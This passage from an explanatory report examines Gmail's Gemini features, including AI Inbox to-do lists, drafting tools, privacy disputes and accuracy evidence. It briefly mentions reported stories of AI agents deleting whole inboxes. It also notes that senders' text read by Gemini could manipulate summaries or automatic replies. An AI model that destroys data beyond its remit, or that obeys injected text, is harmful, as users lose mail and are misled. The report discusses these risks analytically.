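Gmail could reduce the risk by listing more emails. Suppose it had to list 20 to catch all 8. Recall would rise to 100%, but precision would fall to 40%, with 12 false alarms instead of 3. Dismissing the nine extra ones would take a minute and a half, which is worth it to catch the electricity bill but not a webinar invitation. The longer list would also help only if people kept reading it, and many would stop if most items were useless. Barnes told The Verge that there is no limit on how many to-dos Gmail may suggest, and the article raised the concern that a long list would just recreate the overfull inbox in a new design.

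The right balance varies from user to user. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users agree on how serious each kind of mistake is for spam but not for importance, which is why Priority Inbox had personal thresholds. Google's help page describes no setting for making AI Inbox's list longer or shorter, and it doesn't explain what effect a rating has. Android Authority's reviewer wanted to be able to specify emails that should always or never appear.

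The feedback buttons are also limited because they appear only beside items on the list. A user can reject the three false alarms but has no button for reporting the missed bill. Priority Inbox let users correct both kinds of error. Unless Gmail also learns from what people do in the ordinary inbox, such as paying attention to an email that AI Inbox left out, it will learn more about false alarms than about missed tasks.

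Precision and recall also don't measure whether a to-do is worded correctly. If Gmail lists the electricity bill but gives the due date as the 21st instead of the 12th, the bill still counts as one of the seven correct items, even though the user may pay late.

### From the tester version to later ones

The version that trusted testers used in January ran only in a browser and had no way to mark a task as done, though Barnes said Google was working on one. Google had added a checkmark beside each to-do by the time it released the beta to Ultra subscribers.

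The largest set of changes came in May. Android Authority's *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users* (2026) reports that Google announced links to relevant documents in to-dos, and draft replies that use context from several threads. New buttons would let users draft a response, open a document or update a calendar entry from the list. Google also added ways to remove unhelpful suggestions and mark whole threads as read.

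| | Tester version, January | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Web browser | Browser and phone app |
| Mark a to-do as done | No | Yes |
| Archived mail | Appeared in one test | Left out, according to Google |
| Sources | Gmail | Gmail, chat and other sources |
| Draft replies and linked files | Not part of the view | Announced in May; one tester hadn't seen them by late June |

The tester, Android Authority's reviewer, had AI Inbox on two accounts and saw no draft replies or linked files on either. Google may not have finished releasing these features, or none of his tasks may have called for them. By October, Mehta was describing direct replies as part of the product.

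### Tasks that Gemini would carry out

Google appears to be preparing a version of AI Inbox that does some tasks itself. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, examined the Gmail app released in late September and found text for buttons and labels that users couldn't yet see. A "Start with Gemini" button would appear beside a to-do. After the user tapped it, the item would show as "In progress", then as "Needs your input" if Gemini lacked a detail, and finally as "Ready for review". Gangwar takes this to mean Gemini would wait for the user's confirmation before sending an email or marking a task complete.

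There was no sign of a launch by early December. Companies often put text for unfinished features into their apps, and some of those features never come out.

Google has released a similar tool outside Gmail called Tasks in Gemini, an agent in the Gemini app that carries out jobs in several steps. It began in May under the name Gemini Spark, and on November 17 Google made it free in six countries, including the United States. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* that it can now telephone businesses, book appointments and make purchases. Users can set a budget, and Gemini has to ask before it gives out payment details or private account information. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) promises "deeper Google Workspace integration" for the agent. The hidden text in Gmail includes an "Open task" button and the instruction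 "Accomplish this Task", so AI Inbox may eventually hand its to-dos to the same agent, but Google hasn't announced such a link.

If it does, false alarms will cause more trouble. A mistaken to-do now takes a few seconds to dismiss. With an agent, a user who tapped "Start with Gemini" on a bill they had already paid in cash could have a second payment waiting for approval, and would have to catch the mistake at the review step.

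## How Gmail drafts, suggests and corrects text

Only the user sees Gmail's summaries, inbox answers and to-do lists, but its three writing tools produce text that goes to someone else under the user's name. The user can check a date in a summary against the original email, but someone who receives a reply with the wrong date will probably assume that the user chose it, and may treat it as a promise.

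### Help Me Write, Suggested Replies and Proofread

Help Me Write drafts an email from an instruction, such as "Decline the meeting on Thursday", that the user types into a bar at the bottom of the message window. It also has buttons that make existing text more formal, friendlier or shorter. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced in July that paying users could also type their own follow-up instructions, for instance to add a deadline. They can also undo and redo the changes. On its help page, Google advises users to name the recipient, the subject and the tone they want, and to mention a specific email or file if the facts matter.

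Suggested Replies works without a prompt from the user. Gmail writes possible responses based on the email the user received and shows them below it. The user can tap one, edit it and send it. Google warns that suggestions may not always be available.

Proofread works on text the user has already written. According to Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026), it can improve conciseness, sentence structure, word choice and the use of active voice, as well as spelling and grammar. Chrome Unboxed reports that the suggestions appear as underlines, which the user clicks to accept.

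Proofread's style changes can also change the meaning of a draft. If a user writes "I think I can probably come on Friday", a more concise version might be "I can come on Friday", which removes the uncertainty. Rewriting "The deposit was paid on Monday" in the active voice requires naming who paid it, and the draft may not include that information.

### Smart Reply and Smart Compose

Google published detailed accounts of two earlier writing tools, and both worked quite differently from Gemini.

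Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe a system that chose replies from a list. It first filtered out messages that didn't call for a short answer, which left about 11% of them. An early language model then scored replies by how likely each was as a response to the message:

P(reply | message) = P(w₁ | message) × P(w₂ | message, w₁) × P(w₃ | message, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the reply. The model could have written its own replies, but Google didn't let it because the most likely response in real mail may be ungrammatical or too familiar ("thanks hon!"). Instead, Google built the list from sentences that many users had sent, grouped them by meaning and had people check the groups.

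The system then showed three replies with different meanings. The model strongly favoured positive answers, so Google added a rule that if the best candidates included a clear yes but no refusal, the system replaced the third one with a refusal. When someone asked about joining a meeting the next day, it offered two ways of accepting and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Variety seems to have helped, because people clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often when Google turned off the rules that ensured it. At the time, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, a separate Google email app.

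Smart Compose predicted the next words as the user typed. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that the system had to make a new prediction on almost every keystroke, usually within 60 milliseconds. Google trained the English model on about 8 billion messages. Besides the typed words, the model used the subject line, the email being answered, the date and the user's region, so it could suggest "Happy Thanksgiving" in November. Gmail showed a prediction only when the model's confidence passed a threshold.

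Smart Compose also learned from the individual user. Google trained a small personal model on the mail each user had sent in the past few months and blended its predictions with those of the general model:

P = αP(personal) + (1 − α)P(general)

The weight α sets how much the personal model counts, and 0.4 worked best in Google's tests. In one of the team's examples, a user typed "Will this work for sm". The general model completed "sm" as "small group", while the personal model completed it as "smartcompose", the name of the user's project. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the general model gives "small" 25% and "smartcompose" 1%, while the personal model gives them 5% and 50%. The blend gives "small" 17% and "smartcompose" about 21%, so Gmail would suggest "smartcompose". After Google added personal models, users accepted suggestions about 6% more often.

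In tests, Smart Compose also assumed people's gender from their jobs, suggesting "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse. In response, Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. Gmail still offers Smart Compose, and Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* warns that the feature's predictions may not be factually correct.

### What a general language model changes

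Smart Reply could answer "Can you come on Friday?" with "Yes, I can", but it couldn't add that the user's train arrives at six. Smart Compose could finish a sentence about the train only after the user started writing it. A general language model can follow an instruction, read a long conversation, combine facts from several documents and change the tone of a whole email while keeping its content.

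In 2024 Google introduced reply suggestions that users could preview, edit or send at once (*Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies*, 2024). In May 2025 Google announced a version that would imitate a person's usual greetings, formality and length, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail getting personalized smart replies as Google Vids adds AI avatars* (2025). Google adopted the name Suggested Replies with the January 2026 launch.

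Because Gemini writes replies freely, it can invent a price or include a booking code from the wrong trip. Smart Reply could suggest an unsuitable reply, but it couldn't make those mistakes because it chose from a list. Google's help page for Suggested Replies doesn't mention a rule like the one that made Smart Reply offer a refusal. Gemini may offer refusals without such a rule, but Google hasn't published figures on how often it does.

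Having Gmail draft a whole email also changes what the user does. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Fu and colleagues that compared suggesting single sentences with suggesting complete messages. People who received complete messages acted as editors and finished faster, while those who received sentences kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content. Help Me Write drafts complete messages, although a user who writes the email first and asks only for a shorter version keeps more control.

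Google's evidence that people like the results is thin. Munis reported in January that 70% of enterprise users who used Help Me Write in Docs or Gmail took Gemini's suggestion, according to Google's internal data. But PhoneArena (2024) reported that Google had given a 70% figure at a conference in April 2024. Either the share hadn't changed in almost two years or Google was reusing an old number, which can't be evidence about Gemini 3. The figure also appears to count people, not drafts, so someone who accepted one draft out of ten might be counted.

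### Imitating the user's style

Barnes told reporters that the AI learns a user's writing style, typical greetings and sign-offs from past emails, and "what's going on in your life". Google hasn't explained how this works. Gmail might train a small personal model, as Smart Compose did, but a large language model can imitate a user's emails without one if the system adds a few of them to the request.

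It therefore matters which emails the tool imitates. Someone who signs off "Love, J" to her sister and "Regards, Joanna Pike" to her landlord has two styles, and a draft to the landlord should follow only the second. Android Authority reported that the tool would adjust for a person who writes briefly to their team and more formally to senior managers. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) promises only that drafts will match the user's previous emails, and does not mention the recipient. When the user writes to a new contact, the tool has no earlier emails to that person to imitate.

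Past emails may also become a worse guide to how a user writes as she uses the tool more. If she sends many Gemini drafts unedited, Gmail will be learning partly from its own writing, unless Google excludes those drafts from the sent mail it draws on.

Free users can expect replies that fit the conversation, but these may not imitate how they write. In January, Google described the free Suggested Replies as matching "how you write". According to its help page, it now offers personalised replies only to people with an eligible Google AI or Workspace plan. Google may have changed the terms since the launch, or its January post may have been unclear about the difference between the free and paid versions.

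### Adding facts from other emails and files

The May 2026 update also let Help Me Write take facts from Gmail and Google Drive. Android Authority gives the example of asking it to include the budget numbers from last month's presentation. According to Google's help page, the tool also "proactively" adds details such as flight times, soccer schedules and hotel booking codes.

In February, Barnes presented the feature to business customers using the example of a quick status email to a manager named Aisha about a series of events in national parks. Gmail would fill in the dates and budgets from the user's emails, chats and Drive files. The May notice mentions only Gmail and Drive, so it is unclear whether the general release also uses chats.

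Gmail has to find these facts before it writes a draft, so the draft can give Aisha an outdated budget for the same reasons an inbox answer can give an old price.

Drafts also carry a risk that inbox answers don't. A detail can be accurate and relevant but unsuitable for the recipient. Suppose a user asks for an email to a caterer about the price of a wedding menu, and Gmail adds a rival caterer's quote from another thread. The user is entitled to see that quote, but the caterer isn't. Google's notice and help page don't describe any check on whether a recipient should see a detail, so the user has to notice it. (Google's own handling of the mail is a separate privacy question.)

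### The aunt's question: cake or pie?

In its launch post, Google illustrated Suggested Replies with the example of a family gathering. An aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie, and Gmail drafts an answer in the user's style.

Suppose the aunt is called Carol, and the user's cousin Ben has written in a separate thread that he ordered a surprise birthday cake for their grandmother. Carol has copied the grandmother on her email.

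| What the answer depends on | Where Gmail could find it | What the draft might wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone else is bringing cake | Ben's email | Nobody is |
| Why Carol wants to change | Possibly nowhere, if her oven has broken and she didn't mention it | She has no preference |
| Whether any guest has an allergy | An old email about a child who can't eat nuts | The child isn't coming |
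| Who will read the reply | The address line | Only Carol |
| What the user wants | Nowhere, unless the user has written it down | The user is happy with either |

If Gmail uses only the current conversation, it may write "Cake sounds wonderful!" The reply is friendly and fits the question, so the user could easily send it without thinking of Ben, and the family would then have two cakes and no pie.

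A version that draws on other emails might find Ben's message and write, "Ben is already bringing a cake for Grandma's birthday, so pie would be perfect." The extra information lets the draft answer Carol correctly, but it also spoils the grandmother's surprise.

The user can avoid both problems by telling Help Me Write to ask Carol for pie without giving a reason. But the user has then already made the decision and typed nearly as many words as the reply needs. Most of the work in a short personal email is deciding what to say. The tool is more useful when the user knows what to say but the email is long or awkward to write, as with a formal complaint to an airline.

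### How recipients judge AI-assisted email

The aunt might also mind that a machine wrote the reply. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida studied this question in the workplace. For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), they surveyed 1,158 full-time U.S. professionals, according to PsyPost.

Participants read versions of a congratulatory message and learned whether its writer had used low, medium or high AI assistance. USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications* explains that the researchers also highlighted the parts AI had written or edited. Participants then judged both the message and its sender.

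The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% viewed a supervisor as sincere when the level of AI assistance was low, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor relied heavily on AI. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Perceived sincerity fell more than perceived professionalism, by 31 to 43 percentage points compared with 22 to 26.

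People rated their own use of AI similarly at all three levels but judged supervisors more harshly as the level rose. Cardon's explanation is that people assume they read their own drafts carefully but imagine that a manager didn't take the time.

Accepting a few Proofread corrections in Gmail is close to the study's low level, while sending a Help Me Write draft written from a one-line instruction is close to its high level. The results therefore suggest that Proofread poses little risk to a sender's reputation but that an unedited draft could do real damage, at least if the recipient finds out.

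Unlike ordinary email, the study told participants what AI had written. Its percentages are therefore best read as reactions to an email that the recipient knows, or strongly suspects, is AI-written. The University of Florida's article also states that employees can often detect AI-generated text, but the study's design can't show this, and Cardon noted that participants in past research struggled to tell AI text from human writing. The survey measured opinions of a sample message, not how people treat a manager they have known for years.

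A preregistered experiment by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had similar results. It assigned 547 people to groups that differed in who had supposedly written a message and in what medium. The researchers found a clear "AI penalty" both for messages written entirely by AI and for those a person had written with AI's help. The second finding is less reassuring for users of Proofread than Cardon and Coman's results are. The two studies can be consistent if participants took "AI-assisted" to mean more than a grammar check, but the label alone doesn't show how much help people will accept.

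According to USC Marshall, Cardon's other research found that workers tolerate AI in routine, factual emails but judge it more harshly in performance reviews, sympathy messages and persuasive writing. Google's list of business uses for Help Me Write includes many routine emails, such as progress reports and sending out documents, but also feedback to colleagues and messages between teachers and parents. One example on the help page is an apology to a child's teacher, and in November Google suggested a thank-you note after a job interview. Recipients probably care more about sincerity in such notes than in a progress report.

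Better imitation of a user's style should make AI drafts harder to recognise, which protects the individual sender. Cardon expects it to do wider harm, because readers who can't tell the difference may start to suspect everyone's email. The survey didn't test that prediction.

### What the user still has to check

With all three of Gmail's writing tools, the user decides whether to send the email. Google's launch post describes the user refining a suggested reply "before giving it your approval", and its help page tells the user to tap Send after a chance to edit. Neither requires the user to read the draft first. Google also warns that Gemini may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information and that users shouldn't rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

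Help Me Write and Suggested Replies have a "Sources" button that shows which emails Gemini used. In Help Me Write, it also shows which documents. Users can open these sources to check facts such as a flight time or a budget. They can't edit the list of sources in Suggested Replies, so if Gmail has used the wrong email, they have to correct the text by hand.

The sources can't show whether the user wants to accept an invitation, or whether "I'll send it by Friday" is a promise they can keep. The user also has to check whether every recipient should read every detail. With Ben's cake, the Sources button would lead to a real email that confirms the draft, but only someone who knew about the surprise would see why the draft shouldn't be sent.

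## The case for and against Gemini in the inbox

Gmail users are responsible for checking what Gemini writes. Google argues that the help is worth this effort because many people can't keep up with their mail. Some people who already keep up see little for Gemini to improve. Privacy critics think Google should have asked before letting Gemini read anyone's mail, even if it never made a mistake.

### Google's case

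In its launch post, Google said that email volume was at an all-time high and that managing the flow of information had become as important as the emails themselves, but it gave no figures. *Discover Gmail's new AI features transforming your inbox* (Wilson, 2026) cites Yahoo, another email provider, for the claim that the average person gets dozens of emails a day and acts on fewer than five. If that is right, people read most of their mail only to learn that it needs no action, and Google wants to do that sorting for them.

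Barnes, who has run Gmail's product side since January 2025, made the case at more length in his March 2026 interview with Lichtenberg. He said people feel weighed down by information, some at work and some at home, and that the unread count can embarrass them. Someone with 4,000 unread emails might tell him "don't judge me". An answer or a short list of tasks at least gives such a person somewhere to start, while a better search tool would find them more emails to read.

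Barnes divided users into three types:

- "Cutting-edge AI adopters" want to try radically new ways of working and will accept a fair amount of risk.
- Cautious learners aren't sure what relationship they want with AI. They would like to understand it first and see how it fits their values and goals.
- Pragmatic everyday users don't want to configure anything or learn a new routine. They want AI that solves a specific problem.

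He gave no figures for the size of each group. The third type helps explain why thread summaries appear without any setup. Android Authority's reviewer behaved much like this type of user. He had mostly ignored Gemini in Google's office apps, including the side panel and Help Me Write, but found AI Inbox useful.

Google also argues that an assistant has to know the user. "They don't want a generic assistant," Barnes told reporters in January, according to Munis. A survey by Google Workspace and The Harris Poll found that 92% of knowledge workers aged 22 to 39 wanted personalised AI. That group is young and Google had an interest in the result, but the argument doesn't depend on the survey. Barnes told Wilson that Gemini could plan a holiday knowing where the user likes to go, what they usually spend and who is travelling with them, which he compared to having a "chief of staff". An assistant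 that couldn't read the user's mail would have to ask for these details.

Shein (2026) reports in *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* that Barnes responded to privacy concerns in April by comparing the use of Gemini to inviting it into a private room with your inbox. He said that all information about the inbox "evaporates" when Gemini leaves. According to Google's *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026), Gemini processes only what the user asks for and doesn't keep it, and Google doesn't train its foundational models on personal emails. Because Google already stores the mail, a Gmail user who wants AI help doesn't have to give private messages to a second company, as they would by pasting them into a rival's chatbot.

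The analogy fits inbox answers, which begin with the user's question, better than it fits thread summaries, which can appear without an invitation.

Lichtenberg also asked about widely shared stories of AI agents deleting someone's whole inbox. Barnes called them cautionary tales and said trust takes years to earn and can disappear quickly. He wants to limit the risk by going slowly. For now, the user decides whether to send a suggested reply. As the models improve, Gmail would suggest actions for the user to approve, and eventually users could tell it to answer certain kinds of email automatically.

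### What Google gains

Wilson describes Gmail as the way Google hopes to sell people on AI, much as free storage once drew them to its other services. If 1% of Gmail's three billion users paid about $20 a month for Google AI Pro, Google would take in about $7.2 billion a year. (The 1% is an illustration, and subscribers also get storage and other services for the money.)

That is a small amount for Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). At that rate, the extra subscriptions would add about 1.4% to Alphabet's yearly revenue. Google reported more than 325 million paid consumer subscriptions on its *Q4 earnings call* early in the year, but that total includes YouTube Premium, so it doesn't show how many people pay for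 AI.

Google probably has more at stake in competition with other AI companies. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gmail is getting a Gemini-inspired overhaul* (2026) expected the launch to intensify Google's rivalry with Microsoft and OpenAI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thinks Gmail is following Google Search, which Google has been disrupting itself before someone else does. Search and related advertising brought in $63.3 billion in the third quarter, and one investor quoted by Huamani said investors were worried that AI would shrink that business. If people get used to asking an assistant for help, Google would want that assistant to be Gemini.

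These motives give Google a reason to put Gemini in front of people who haven't asked for it, including the cautious learners Barnes says he wants to reassure. His argument could still be right, since people are unlikely to keep paying for an assistant that wastes their time.

### People who already manage their mail

Peters, the Verge reporter who tried AI Inbox, already had an email system that he had spent decades refining. He writes in *Google’s AI Inbox could be a glimpse of Gmail’s future* that he decides what to do with each email as soon as he can and then archives it. Only emails he hasn't decided on stay in his inbox, so it already works as a to-do list.

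For the test, he let six emails build up, a high number for him. AI Inbox turned them into a page so long that he had to scroll on his laptop to read it. It also brought back two archived conversations that needed no attention, because he and his wife already had a plan for the tax paperwork and were discussing potty training in person.

Google's later rule against archived mail would have removed both items, but Gemini still has no information about what a couple has settled at home or a fee paid in cash. A better language model alone wouldn't solve this. Access to calendars and chats might help, but it would also give Gemini more of users' data, which is what privacy critics object to.

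Peters's complaint about length can be put as a simple condition. Suppose an email takes r seconds to read and its summary takes s seconds, and the user opens a share p of the emails anyway to check them. The summaries save time on average only if

s + p × r < r, or p < 1 − s/r

If a long thread takes two minutes to read and its summary takes ten seconds, the summary saves the user time unless they open more than about 92% of such threads. If a short email takes eight seconds to read and its summary takes five, the user loses time if they open more than about 38% of such emails. These timings are invented, and the formula leaves out the harm a wrong summary could do. Still, the examples show why two sensible people could disagree about the same feature. It offers much to someone who gets long threads and can skip most of them, but almost nothing to someone who gets a few short emails that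 all need a decision.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport holds a more general version of this view in *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?* He found that Cora, another company's AI email tool, couldn't take over handling his mail, and he proposed that doing so might be a good modern test of machine intelligence. Newer models may well do better than Cora, but many replies, like the one to the aunt about cake or pie, also depend on what the user wants.

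Dana McKay, the RMIT researcher who expects many people to ignore whatever AI Inbox leaves out, told Information Age that the ideal product would let people set their own priorities with the help of summaries. Google may move in that direction, since Barnes told Peters that users could eventually ask AI Inbox to watch for emails from a particular person.

Peters also accepts that the view could be very useful to less organised people, and he agrees with Barnes that it works best alongside the ordinary inbox. In the longer term, he worries that people would rely on Google's AI to manage their mail instead of working out a system that suits them. He had used the tool for less than two days, and only on his personal account, so his article is better evidence of what an organised user values than of how well AI Inbox works.

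### The privacy critics

Proton, a Swiss company that sells a rival email service, objects that Google gives Gemini broad access to inboxes by default and leaves users to work out how to turn it off. Its guide to turning off Gemini recommends switching to Proton Mail. Proton also sells an AI writing assistant, Scribe, as an optional add-on, so its position is compatible with AI in email if the user agrees first.

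Proton says that 95% of people never change the default settings on their phones and computers. If so, we can tell very little about whether people want Gemini from the fact that they leave it on. Proton adds that turning it off also disables older functions such as spellchecking, so even a user who objects to Gemini may leave it on.

In *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, Mitch Jackson (2026), writing as a lawyer, points out that Google leaves smart features off by default in Europe and Japan. He argues that asking users first is therefore technically possible, and that Google has chosen not to do so in the United States. "Surveillance" is a loaded word, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

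The same reasoning applies to people who write to Gmail users, though Proton's guide doesn't make this point. Suppose a woman who uses another email service writes to her brother's Gmail address about her medical diagnosis. She may not know that Gemini is on, and only her brother can agree to its use or turn it off, even though the information is about her.

A defender of Google could reply that recipients have always been free to show a letter to a secretary, and that Gmail's spam filter has processed senders' mail for years without their consent. Requiring every sender's consent would make the filter unworkable too, so critics who want that rule for Gemini need to explain why Gemini is different. They could argue that a spam filter only sorts messages, while Gemini writes new statements about the people in them and may put a detail from one conversation into a draft to someone else. That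 difference is real, but it supports limits on what Gemini does with senders' information more clearly than it supports requiring each sender's consent.

At Google's January briefing, Barnes switched from his own account to a demonstration account because he wasn't ready to show the world his personalised AI Inbox, according to BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*. The incident shows how revealing AI Inbox can be, since a page that condenses someone's bills, trips and family plans is more sensitive than most of the individual emails behind it. Barnes wasn't being inconsistent, because showing that page to reporters is much more intrusive than having software compile it.

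Both sides sometimes confuse Personal Intelligence with Gmail features such as thread summaries. Much of Proton's warning concerns Personal Intelligence, which Fortune (2026) describes as a way to connect the Gemini app to Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Proton says information shared this way could help personalise advertising. Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026) specifies that this applies only if people connect their content to eligible Google services, and not by default. The warning therefore doesn't apply to someone who only sees thread summaries. On the other side, Barnes's phrase "totally opt-in" in the March interview referred to connecting Personal Intelligence, not to the summaries.

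Some critics are open to using Gemini, depending on how Google runs it. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, likes using it to make tables in Google Sheets but doesn't want it reading his email, and he complains that the settings force him to accept both or neither. Harper (2026), in *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make*, thinks the new features look useful as long as Google's commitment to choice and privacy is more than superficial.

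### Four questions in dispute

1. Is the output reliable enough to save time? Barnes's case depends on this for people with overfull inboxes. If they have to open most of the emails anyway, Peters's objection applies to them too. A good result would still leave the privacy critics unmoved.

2. What happens to the mail that Gemini reads? Google says that it doesn't keep the mail or train its foundational models on it. Proton doesn't trust Google to keep its promises, so the dispute is partly about what anyone outside the company can check.

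3. Does a default with an off switch amount to consent? Everyday users who don't want to configure anything would miss useful features if Google left them off. The same people are the least likely to find the switch if they object. Google and its critics can agree on how these users behave and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

4. Can outsiders manipulate the assistant? Anyone who knows a Gmail address can send text to it, and Gemini may then read that text. In Barnes's analogy, strangers can leave notes in the private room. A note that distorts a summary misleads the user, who may still notice. If Gmail reaches the stage where it answers some mail automatically, a reply could go out before the user has seen anything wrong.

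## Does it get things right and save time?

Google doesn't appear to have published an error rate for any of Gmail's Gemini features or a measurement of the time they save, and its January announcement included neither. Barnes told Lichtenberg that the company relies heavily on test cases but gave no scores. The 70% figure Munis reported for Help Me Write is the share of people who accepted a suggestion, but someone can accept a draft with a wrong date in it, or accept one and then spend five minutes fixing it.

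Without those figures, we have to rely on other evidence. Reviewers have used Gmail's features, but each tried them on their own mail and most didn't count errors. Researchers have measured accuracy on a very large set of questions about email, but with older models and a simpler system than Gmail's. The best evidence on saving time comes from an experiment with Microsoft's competing assistant.

### What reviewers found

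Peters reviewed AI Inbox for The Verge on January 9, after using it for a few hours with a personal inbox of six emails. Much of what it told him was true, including a reminder about tax paperwork, but the reminder was no use to him because he and his wife already had a plan for the paperwork. A test that only compared AI Inbox's sentences with the emails would have marked the reminder as correct.

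A January 15 review in The New York Times (2026), which also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI in gmail. Here’s what to know* (2026), was more favourable. The reviewer had been writing to a preschool about enrolling a daughter, and the girl's pediatrician had sent a questionnaire. Marketing emails then cluttered the inbox, but AI Inbox listed both tasks and left out the marketing. The reviewer also liked searching by question but, as a professional writer, found the free writing tools mostly unhelpful.

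Both tasks that AI Inbox listed were real, though two is a tiny sample. The review doesn't mention any check for tasks that AI Inbox missed, so we can't judge how complete the list was.

The Wall Street Journal (2026) published its impressions on January 18, so all three newsrooms wrote within ten days of the announcement, when AI Inbox was still in testing.

Brady Snyder of Android Authority, who has more than 100,000 emails in his inboxes, used a later version for a few weeks and published his findings in June. AI Inbox gave him the parking warning described earlier, which came from an email with a vague subject line. It also showed him bills that were almost due and confirmed that someone had picked up his Best Buy order.

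But at times his lists looked bare, and he thought the feature probably filtered out too much. It also handled some emails differently for him and his partner. He recommends using AI Inbox as a safety net and not relying on it for important dates or tasks.

Following that advice limits how much time the feature can save. A person who can't rely on the list still has to read the ordinary inbox, so the few seconds Snyder spends on AI Inbox several times a day add to his usual reading time. In return, it reminds him of things he would have forgotten, which may be worth far more than a few seconds even though it doesn't get him through his email faster.

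### One thread against a whole inbox

An older test shows how much the result can depend on the task. Around May 2025, about six months before Gemini 3, John Brandon tried Gemini on roughly 650,000 emails for the Tom's Guide article *I'm using Gemini now for my Gmail and there's one major discovery*, having noticed its icon in Gmail only about a week earlier.

Thread summaries were accurate every time he tried them, and he found he had to reread conversations less. Gemini mostly failed to answer questions about the whole inbox. When he asked whom he had emailed most that year, it named two people he had barely dealt with. When he asked which topics he had discussed and replied to most, it listed newsletters. It found four emails with shipping labels, though the previous two months contained several dozen.

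He estimated that requests to help clean up the inbox worked about 25% of the time. One that worked was to show all emails with an attachment from May 2024, which an ordinary Gmail search can also do with just a date range and a filter.

The pattern fits the difference between summarising an open thread and searching a whole inbox. But Brandon used the Gemini side panel, not the inbox answers Google launched in January 2026. Although the failures he encountered are a good guide to which questions Gmail might get wrong, they can't show how often it does so now.

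Users can also lose time when Gemini won't do a task. In March 2026, a writer with well over a thousand unread emails described five such cases in Android Authority's *Gemini in Gmail needs these five upgrades* (2026). Gemini could list the unread emails but not delete them. It wouldn't unsubscribe the writer from newsletters whose last five issues were unopened, and it could write a holiday message but not turn on the automatic reply. The writer thought deleting and unsubscribing in bulk would cut hours of work to minutes.

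These refusals aren't errors. An assistant that deletes nothing can't delete the wrong thing. But they mean that much of the tedious work stays with the user. (One of the five complaints, the lack of voice prompts in Gmail, has since lost most of its force with the arrival of Gmail Live.)

In the most recent of these tests, Tom's Guide's *I emailed myself every day for a month and let Gemini write*, published on October 10, 2026, Amanda Caswell had Gemini answer emails she sent to herself. The replies sounded like an HR department at first, and she concluded that AI email assistants are efficient but rarely personal. Emailing oneself is a reasonable way to test tone, but it is less suited to testing accuracy because no one else is waiting for a correct price or a promise the user can keep.

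### What one reviewer's inbox can show

Snyder's experience is only one case, but it is enough to show that AI Inbox sometimes fails by treating the same email differently for two people who live together.

It is much weaker evidence of how often failures happen. Take a reviewer who checks 20 thread summaries against the original emails, and assume that 3% of all summaries contain a harmful error. The chance that the reviewer finds no errors at all is

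0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So more than half of such reviewers would honestly report that every summary was accurate. To be reasonably confident that the true rate of harmful errors was below 3%, a reviewer would need to see about 99 summaries in a row without one. Brandon doesn't say how many he checked, but he is unlikely to have carefully compared 99 summaries with their threads in a week of casual use.

The reviewers' inboxes are also unusual. Peters had six emails, Snyder has more than 100,000, and Brandon had about 650,000. A person with 3,000 emails, mostly receipts and school messages, can't estimate how well the features would work for her by averaging their results. Checking more summaries in the same inbox would only improve the estimate for that person's mail.

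Missed emails are the hardest failures for a reviewer to notice. Brandon could tell that shipping labels were missing because he knew he had dozens. Snyder noticed gaps partly because his partner's list sometimes differed from his. Without such a clue, a reviewer can't tell from a short task list whether the week was quiet or AI Inbox missed half the tasks.

Peters, the Times reviewer and Snyder all say whether AI Inbox felt useful, but none reports timing their email with and without it. This makes their reviews better evidence about errors than about time saved.

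### Measured accuracy on questions about email

Of the tests with measured results, *EnronQA* is the most similar to Gmail's feature for answering questions about a user's inbox. Researchers at Stanford University and the software company Snowflake built it with 103,638 emails from 150 Enron employees' inboxes and 528,304 questions about those emails.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the questions, and automatic checks removed bad ones. Each question had to be specific enough for a model to pick the right email out of ten similar ones. Two different models had to give the same answer after reading the email, and both had to fail to guess it without the email. The last check was for overall quality.

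The researchers then tested complete systems. A search program picked the five best matches from all 103,638 emails, and a language model used them to write an answer. Another model compared that answer with the reference answer. The researchers tried two search methods: BM25, which looks for the words in the question and gives rare words more weight, and ColBERTv2, which compares embeddings.

| Search method | Right email in the top five | Correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B | Correct answers, GPT-4o |
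|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 87.5% | 72.1% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| ColBERTv2 (embeddings) | 54.1% | 65.8% | 74.6% | 74.9% |

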